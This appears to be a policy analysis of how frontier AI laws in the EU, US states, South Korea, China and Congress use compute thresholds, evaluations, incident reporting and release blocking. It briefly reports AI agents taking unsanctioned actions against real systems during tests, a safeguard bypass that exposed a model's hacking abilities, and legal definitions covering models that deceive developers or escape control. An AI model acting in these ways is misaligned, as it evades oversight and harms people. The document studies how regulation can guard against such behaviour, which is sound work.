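The measures that regulators can know earliest are also the crudest, so Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as an "initial filter". A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator, evaluate the model and take a few precautions, such as better security. The evaluations would then determine which further safeguards the model needed, and the regulator could lift any precautions that proved unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks a contaminant's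 concentration before deciding whether to do a full ecological assessment. Bommasani and colleagues also think that compute thresholds, if regulators use them at all, may work best as an inexpensive first screen.

Under this compromise, if the threshold selects a harmless model, the developer pays for tests that can clear it, but if it misses a dangerous model, the rule never requires anyone to test it. Suppose the threshold selects 80% of dangerous models and the tests detect 89% of those. The regulator will then find about 71% of dangerous models, and even perfect tests would raise that only to 80%. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold low, as long as the tests are affordable.

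A regulator also needs a way to cover models below the threshold. ESM3, a biology model, was trained with about 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it, because the Act allows this for models with equivalent capabilities or impact. One-off studies could help identify such models, because researchers can test a model regardless of its training compute.

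The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US government to define frontier models by their risk-relevant capabilities. Such a definition should track risk more closely than a fixed compute threshold would, but if it depended on measured capabilities, a developer might have to test its model to find out whether the law required testing.

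## Thresholds and reporting duties in current law

The EU, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to decide which models their laws cover, and require developers to assess those models and report what they find. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and the others are already in force. The laws specify who must assess a model and who must receive the findings, but none requires a particular test.

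### Which models the laws cover

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which Article 51 defines by their "high-impact capabilities". A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have these capabilities unless the developer successfully argues otherwise. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

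California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and does not allow that argument. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two figures.

South Korea also uses 10^26, but only as one of three conditions. A model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

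Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^25 calculations. The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but the other four laws do not cover it. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 calculations would have the full set of duties in the EU. In California it would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, but it would not need a safety framework or have to publish test results.

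Revenue also differs from the spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. A well-funded start-up that spent $1 billion on training before it had many customers would be a large developer under their wording but not under the state laws.

The state laws count later training as well as the main run toward their threshold of 10^26 calculations. A model whose main run took 9.5 × 10^25 calculations is just below the threshold, and another 6 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning would put it over.

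### The EU's evaluation duty and its Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Act does not say which protocols count. European standards bodies could eventually write a harmonised standard, and a developer that followed it could presume it was complying with the law. Schwab and colleagues report that no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models.

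For now the Code of Practice fills the gap, but only for developers that have signed it. Signatories can cite the Code as evidence of compliance, but according to Schwab and colleagues they do not get the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would bring. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU. The most detailed evaluation rules in the EU are therefore voluntary.

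Before release, a signatory must test for each systemic risk it has identified. The tests may be question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming or human uplift studies, and the developer chooses which to use. By the day the model goes on the market, the developer must normally send the EU's AI Office its report on the model.

After release, it must monitor how the model behaves in use and tell the AI Office about serious incidents. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

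| Harm | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Act's only deadline is "without undue delay". Schwab and colleagues argue that such a duty is hard to enforce because it is never clear when a developer has broken it. The Code's specific deadlines make a breach clear, but they apply only to signatories.

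Reporting duties are weaker for near misses. When a model almost causes a disaster, the developer has to tell the AI Office only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The developer is usually the only one who knows about the near miss, and it also decides whether the event was important enough to report.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 is the narrower successor to the vetoed SB 1047. According to ZwillGen, a US law firm, legislators dropped requirements from the earlier bill including safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure.

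A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for them, responds to the results and uses outside assessors. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) notes that it must also cover the review of assessments before the company releases a model or uses it extensively internally. The law leaves the content to the developer, so a framework could set a demanding threshold or a lax one and still meet the requirement.

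A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. In its report, a large developer summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must separately send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. A law that required reports only at release would not cover this risk, because a company might use a model for months to write code or run experiments before selling it, and might never sell its most capable one.

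Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if it involves the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

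Four kinds of event are critical safety incidents:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- theft of or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

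### One model under two laws

A hypothetical developer with $5 billion in revenue sells its models in both places and has signed the EU Code. In February 2027 it finishes training a model called Heron, which took 2 × 10^26 calculations.

By then the developer should have notified the European Commission. The two-week notification period began when the developer knew that Heron would cross 10^25, well before training ended. California requires no notice at this stage.

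In March, the company's engineers start using Heron to write most of their code. Under SB 53, the company must follow its own published procedure for extensive internal use, and its next summary to the Office of Emergency Services must cover any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from that use. Under the EU Code, the company runs lighter tests at points it chose in advance.

In May, the developer runs a full set of tests, and Heron completes 17 of 40 practice break-ins on simulated networks. Neither law sets a limit for this score. Under EU law, the developer compares the result with a risk tier it defined itself, allows for a safety margin and explains its conclusion to the AI Office. Under California law, it compares the result with a threshold from its own framework. On 1 June, the developer releases Heron, sends the AI Office the full report and publishes a summary for California.

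In September, criminals use Heron to shut down a Lyon hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer learns of Heron's role on 14 September. Under the Code, the developer must make a first report within ten days, by 24 September.

California's reporting deadline probably never starts. One death is far below the law's threshold of 50, nobody stole the model, and Heron did what its users told it to do. If the criminals had told Heron to stop after the first hospital, but it had attacked a second one where another patient died, that would look like a loss of control that caused a death. The developer would then have until 29 September to report it, or 24 hours if the attack were still putting lives at risk.

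### How SB 53 is working

The narrow definition may keep officials from hearing about events they would want to study. In July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. An event like this would probably not be a critical safety incident under California law if no one was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer.

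Small incidents can also add up unnoticed. Ten attacks that each seriously injured six people would harm 60 in total, but none would reach the threshold. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, who found that neither California nor the EU has a mechanism for adding up related incidents or requires near misses to be reported.

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the fullest guide so far to putting the law into practice. The state relies on developers to design suitable safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. Scott Singer, the guide's lead writer, was also a lead writer of the California report that first proposed this approach, so the guide is sympathetic to it.

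Even so, it treats several basic choices as unsettled a year after the law passed, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California needs a stronger supply of evaluators and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, because models could then improve much faster.

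The public has little evidence yet on whether the reports are useful. Incident reports are confidential, and the state's first annual summary of them is not due until 2027.

### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it. In her view, the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version closely follows California's law and drops the original's requirement for outside audits, but it keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

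New York also gives its regulator more information, funding and authority. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay towards the cost of supervision. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the regulator can add reporting duties by rule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that California legislators removed a similar power from their bill and instead told the Department of Technology to recommend updates, which the legislature would then have to pass.

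The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, brought back audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the developer, and must produce a report that the developer publishes with redactions. The duty to have a safety framework also starts in 2028.

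The audit covers compliance with the Act, not the safety of the model. An auditor who found that the developer had skipped a test it promised in its framework would have to report this as a material deviation, but the Act does not require the auditor to assess whether the developer chose the right tests.

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, whereas *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes an emerging patchwork. The thresholds and transparency reports fit the description of a national standard because they are nearly the same in all three laws, but the incident deadlines and audits are closer to a patchwork.

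South Korea's Framework Act and the decree that sets the compute threshold have applied since January 2026. Developers must assess and manage risks throughout a model's life. Schwab and colleagues found no channel in either text for reporting serious incidents, though the government was consulting on a further rule that might add one.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
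| What sets off the duty | 10^25 calculations, or designation | 10^26 calculations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | As California | As California | 10^26 calculations, state-of-the-art ability and severe risk |
| What the developer must assess | Systemic risks | Catastrophic risks, under its own framework | As California | As California, from 2028 | Risks throughout the model's life |
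| Does the law name a test? | No, but it requires adversarial testing | No | No | No | No |
| Who sees the result | AI Office | Public, in summary; emergency office for internal use | Public, in summary; state regulator | Public, in summary; emergency agency and auditor | Science ministry |
| Deadline for serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | None |
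| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The 72-hour reporting period in Illinois starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait for certainty before reporting.

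### Evaluation rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues looked at how common such duties are in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They excluded the US and China. By the end of July 2026, they had found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that dealt with general-purpose AI. These contained 382 relevant provisions, of which only 85 (22%) were binding.

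Of the 20 jurisdictions, 16 have at least one provision on evaluation, but far fewer have one that is legally binding.

| Provisions on evaluation and verification | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 136 |
| Allow or require self-assessment | 90 |
| Allow or require an independent third party | 30 |
| Are in binding law | 6 |
| Are binding and require someone to evaluate | 4 |
| Are binding and reach the developer of the model | 2 |

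The last two are Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and an article of South Korea's Framework Act. Many of the others address organisations that use AI (43 provisions) or national authorities (30). This is partly because a country without a frontier developer has more power over its own banks and ministries than over a company in California.

Schwab and colleagues also coded when each evaluation takes place, with separate labels for periodic, triggered and continuous testing. They report no totals for those labels, but they do break down the related duty to assess systemic risks by timing. Six provisions apply only before release, five only after it and 13 at both stages. Another 31 cover the model's whole life, but in 19 of those a public authority assesses the risks, usually by monitoring the market from outside. Only 14 provisions require or advise a developer to assess risks before release.

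The provisions mention 16 kinds of check, from red-teaming to certification, but the great majority set no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure. Human uplift testing appears only twice, in the EU Code and in a British document on the AI Security Institute's methods. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

These counts measure how much text a jurisdiction has written, not how strict it is. They also make the EU look more complete, because Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the EU's own Act. Formal status can also mislead. Japan has no binding law of this kind, but an expert there told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

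### Leaving the choice of test to the developer

The laws in force therefore set much of the procedure but do not specify the test. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues give the main reason: developers have much of the technical expertise, and AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, while a late one leaves people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by producing evidence that legislators can use later.

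New York's RAISE Act shows how slowly a statute can move. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, the governor signed it in December and the amendment followed in March 2026. A benchmark named in the original bill would have been at least 18 months old before any developer had to use it. If METR is right that benchmarks lose much of their value within months, it would probably have been of little use by then.

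Leaving the choice open also lets developers try different methods. If one company's framework includes a test that finds a serious problem, others can copy the test, and a regulator can see that it works before requiring it.

However, developers can pick convenient tests, and the penalties may encourage this. In California and Illinois, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. A company that promises ten tests and runs nine risks a fine that it could avoid by promising only three and running them all, so careful lawyers will advise it to promise less.

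Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should stop a developer from presenting a trivial test as proof of safety. But they allow statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, and their fines are small. The Illinois General Assembly capped the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer that counts as "large". In the EU, a developer with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million, or 3% of its revenue.

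Results from different developers are also hard to compare, so they are less useful as evidence for policymakers. The machine-readable format that Illinois requires for published summaries makes them easier to collect but does not standardize the tests.

A law can let developers choose their own tests and still let a regulator reject that choice. In the EU, the AI Office sees the full report and can run its own evaluations, and the Commission can ultimately restrict the model. Californian officials can check whether a developer kept its promises, but they cannot reject those promises as too weak. That seems a more serious weakness than the lack of a named test. A regulator with this power could require better elicitation, more runs or a different kind of test as methods improved, without legislators having to amend the law each time.

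## Testing as a condition for releasing a model

A regulator that can reject a developer's tests may also want the power to block the model's release. Governments have built or proposed several arrangements for this, which differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. The more lenient ones let the developer release the model unless officials object, while the strictest make it wait until they approve.

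Delaying a release does some harm, whether or not the model is dangerous. Suppose one new model in 50 is dangerous and official testing always identifies it. Requiring approval before release then delays 49 harmless models for each dangerous one it stops, which is worthwhile if a dangerous release would do more than 49 times as much harm as a delay. If the tests catch only half of the dangerous models, the harm must be more than 98 times as great. The case for requiring approval therefore depends on how long the delay is and how good the tests are.

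### A voluntary test with a secret threshold

The United States has the softest arrangement. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, during a change in White House policy that Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) traces to the April announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a test and a framework for using it.

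The test is a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that definition. The developer can then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners" that will receive it early.

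The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public launch. If the partners then had the model for a month before the public launch, the government would first see it about two months before the public did. The staged release is partly defensive. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital could then look for weaknesses in its own network before criminals had access to the same model.

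The order provides three of the four features of a standing framework: a procedure, a responsible body and a threshold that could serve as a trigger. It does not prescribe the fourth, a consequence. A developer can still release a model that does alarmingly well on the classified test, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

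The test is also narrow. A model that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not become a covered model. The 30-day limit restricts the methods officials can use, too. They could run practice break-ins on simulated networks in that time, but not a laboratory trial like the eight-week one described earlier.

Ropes & Gray, a US law firm, points out that secret criteria may leave developers unsure whether a model is over the threshold. Outsiders also cannot comment on the criteria, although they usually can when a federal agency sets a standard. The uncertainty for developers is manageable, because they can ask, and officials may share their assessments "as appropriate". The lack of public comment is harder to solve, because the public cannot tell whether the NSA has set a strict threshold or one that no current model reaches. The firm adds that developers outside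 the US may face legal or political trouble at home if they give a model to an American intelligence agency.

### From voluntary to expected

CBS News reported in September 2026 that the agencies had completed the framework in August but had not published it. The order therefore remained the main public guide to how the system worked. It does not specify what officials do when a result worries them, which is the most important detail for judging whether the system is a test or an approval process.

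There are signs that testing has become something close to approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes a Senate bill that would require a licence before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". It also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Neither point proves that a developer needs permission to launch a model, but setting a deadline for safety audits goes further than offering to help with testing.

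Ropes & Gray had expected something like this when it analyzed the order. The firm warned that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become a standard that everyone is expected to meet. A company that stays out may face informal pressure and damage to its reputation, especially once its competitors have joined.

An informal approval process can move quickly and adapt to each model, but officials don't have to give reasons. If they ask one developer to wait and let another go ahead, the first has no formal decision to appeal, and outsiders cannot check whether the two models really differed. The order itself gives developers no rights they could enforce in court.

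A government can also use its purchasing power to press developers, by buying only models that have passed an assessment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal framework proposed by OpenAI that includes such a condition. It concludes that the condition would be effective only to the extent that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If developers released 20 models a year and CAISI could assess only 10, officials would have to leave half waiting or relax the rule.

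A purchasing condition also leaves the company free to sell an untested model to everyone else. The institute thinks the rest of OpenAI's plan would have to rely on legal liability for severe harms to be effective, but OpenAI presents liability only as a general principle, without a workable standard.

### Export licences for two models

The US government may already have restricted models without any standing test. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that on 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. The details may be unreliable, since Mills writes for a small news site and does not quote the department's letters.

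According to Mills, the department acted after researchers reported a way around the models' safeguards that could give users access to the models' full hacking abilities. The licence requirement covered foreign nationals working for Anthropic inside the US as well as customers abroad. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models everywhere. On 26 June the department exempted about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies from the requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

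The executive order had set up a test but attached no consequence to the result. On this account, the department imposed a restriction without having published how serious a bypass must be to justify one or what the developer must do to get it lifted. Mills attributes the reversal to negotiated safeguards.

That flexibility has some value because it let officials respond within days to the report of the bypass, essentially a one-off evaluation, without waiting for a rule that anticipated it. But researchers find ways around the safeguards of most models, and without a threshold, a developer cannot know which discovery will lead the government to take its product off the market. The episode would also make the executive order harder to regard as purely voluntary, because a developer deciding whether to cooperate would know that the government had another way to stop it.

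### Restriction after release in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict models under the AI Act, which sets out the steps leading to a restriction. Officials can begin by demanding documents from the developer. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

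Article 92 allows the Office to appoint independent experts and to require access to the model through its ordinary programming interface or by other means, including its source code. Developers must cooperate, and the Commission can fine those that refuse access.

Article 93 then lets the Commission require the developer to comply with its duties. The Commission can require measures to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Formally, the Commission "requests" these measures, but it can fine a developer that ignores the request. The AI Office may first discuss the problem with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

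None of these steps involves a pass mark. The Commission can impose a restriction only if it considers it necessary and appropriate, and no particular score obliges it to act or prevents it from acting. Officials can therefore use whatever evidence is good at the time, so the system still works when a benchmark is no longer informative. For the same reason, a developer cannot work out in advance which result would make it lose access to the European market.

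The larger weakness is timing. The hypothetical model Heron went on sale on 1 June, and the AI Office received the full report that day. If the Office needed two months to evaluate Heron, customers would be using it until August even if the Commission then restricted it immediately. A developer can at least switch off access to a model that it runs on its own computers. A recall achieves much less once the developer has published the model's weights, because anyone may have made a copy. A regulator could sensibly require advance approval only for releases of this kind, which METR also treated as an exception in its proposal for six-monthly trials.

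### Fixed pass marks in China

China requires developers to act before launch, and its standard has the clearest pass marks of any arrangement now in force. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most chatbots. The developer assesses its service, or hires someone to do so, and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials review the file and test the service themselves before the file goes to the national office.

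A developer must complete the filing before it can lawfully launch a service of this kind. The rules do not cover a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is.

The pass marks come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 text contains these requirements:

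| What the assessor checks | Size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to test questions | At least 2,000 | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
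| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

A model that refused everything would get full marks on the first of the two sets of refusal questions and fail the second. The standard therefore limits unnecessary refusals as well as failures to refuse, which most proposals for testing dangerous capabilities do not.

The samples are also large enough to test fairly precisely whether a model meets the main pass mark. If 88% of a model's answers would be acceptable over the long run, it has about a 3% chance of scoring at least 90% on 1,000 random questions. A model whose true rate is 92% has about a 1% chance of failing. By comparison, the 40 practice break-ins in the hospital example left an uncertainty range of nearly 30 percentage points.

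However, a precise overall score doesn't show whether a model fails on one kind of risk. The main bank covers 31 kinds of risk, some of which need only 50 questions each. In a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 questions on one such risk. A model that got all 25 wrong and everything else right would score 97.5% and pass easily. A regulator could prevent this by setting a separate minimum score for each risk, although it would need more questions on each to measure it reliably.

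China sets the pass mark but leaves much of the test to the developer, which also compiles the question banks and so has a reason to write easy questions. Officials' own tests are a partial check on this.

The greatest difference from the Western debate is in the hazards covered. The 31 risks mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public, including politically forbidden content, discrimination and violations of privacy or commercial rights. Under the 2024 text, developers are also to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help someone make malware or biological weapons, but the text sets no test or pass mark for any of these.

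That omission is reasonable. A pass mark of 90% can be tolerable for offensive remarks, where each failure does limited harm and users produce plenty of data, but it is far too low for instructions that could help kill thousands of people. A pass mark suitable for rare catastrophes would have to be so close to 100% that, as Kaur's calculations show, no practical number of prompts could confirm that a model met it. China's system shows that a government can make release depend on a numerical score, but not that the same method would work for the dangers that worry most Western legislators.

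### Four American proposals

By early December 2026, Congress had before it three serious bills or drafts that would let the federal government block a frontier model, and Anthropic had circulated a fourth. None had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, the first three have a similar structure, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department setting up a system of evaluations.

| Proposal | When the model is assessed | Standard it must meet | When the government can block it |
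|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Before internal use or release | Safety standards set by the government | If it seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency orders also possible |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Whatever the regulator requires for a licence | Automatically, until the regulator approves it |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Under a federal evaluation system | No binding federal safety standard | If it is dangerous; the July version required an imminent catastrophic risk |
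| Anthropic's draft | Periodically | None set by the government | If a court accepts that it poses an imminent risk of very serious harm |

The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It is the only one of the three congressional proposals with formal support from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them, so the rule would also cover models a company never intended to sell.

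According to a press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the legislation would include civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues add that the draft would allow CAISI to limit how fast a company's models improve and to require a set level of human oversight. The draft could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other arrangement in this section applies so early in development.

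Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies. His bill would create a full licensing system in which private organisations do the assessments. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, before US policy turned against regulation.

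Licensing gives developers the strongest reason to cooperate, because they cannot release a model until the regulator is satisfied. It also makes the regulator's delays more disruptive, because a shortage of staff holds up harmless models. Under the EU's rule, the same shortage leaves dangerous models on sale.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It grew out of a bill that she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which provided for federal oversight of development as well as deployment. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and sorted their developers into three tiers.

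According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the duties increased with the developer's size. Every frontier developer had to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A large developer also needed a third party to certify that it was following its chosen safety framework. Only the very largest had to persuade a licensed independent verification organisation, a private body recognised by the government, that their safety practices were adequate. Certifying that a company follows its framework is much easier than judging whether its safety practices are adequate, so it makes sense to reserve the harder task for the companies with the most dangerous models.

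The July version also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues confirm that the revised version still gives the government power to block dangerous models. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes an earlier draft from June, under which a state or federal attorney general could instead ask a court to block a product that a verification organisation found too dangerous to release.

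### Who has to go to court

Anthropic's draft bill would again involve the courts, and it sets the highest bar for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

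These figures closely match California's definition of catastrophic risk. But California uses its definition to decide what developers must assess and report, and a definition that suits reporting may be too narrow for an emergency power to block a release. The word "imminent" is a particular problem because a group that used a model to design a pathogen might need several years to produce it, and a court could reasonably doubt that such a risk was imminent on the day of release. The reported wording also specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely. Two judges could agree that a model had a 5% chance of causing 100 deaths and still disagree about whether to block it.

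Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

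Under the earlier cost rule, P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss), if a court gave no weight to C_miss, P would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so no amount of evidence would justify an order. A real court would probably give some weight to the 50 lives in the legal test. But a statute that mentions the consequences of only one of the two errors makes judges more likely to set the cut-off too high.

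Hashim also reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Critics therefore argue that it would leave the country with fewer ways to stop a dangerous model than it has now. Hashim still prefers some parts of the draft to FRONTIER, including its rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

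The argument for involving a court is reasonable. If Mills's account of the export licences is right, officials took two of Anthropic's models off the market without a published standard, and a company treated that way would want a judge between itself and the government. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worries more about rules being enforced against it than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. A court that reviewed the evidence would protect every developer from arbitrary treatment, including those that had offended the administration.

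Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the Senate's leading negotiators have discussed a plan that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

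Suppose a case takes three months to decide. During that time, customers can use a dangerous model if the government must win before blocking it, or have to go without a safe one if the developer must win before releasing it. A short emergency suspension would reduce both harms. For example, the Secretary could stop a model for 30 days and then have to persuade a court to extend the order. The statute would list both kinds of harm.

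Anthropic has promised to revise the draft, according to Hashim and to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim reports that the company's head of federal affairs said the language overriding state law was "not precise enough".

### Mandatory tests and their start dates

Other legislators have proposed making the existing federal test compulsory. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. Mills reports that the agency would test whether the models can help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks, which would fill the main gap in the executive order's coverage. Making the test compulsory would not by itself give the agency power to act on the result.

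In a letter to Senate leaders that month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluation, with assessments before both internal and external deployment. They also asked Congress to let states go further. All three congressional proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place, although Bullock had judged the June forerunner of FRONTIER harmful on balance because it would override so many of them.

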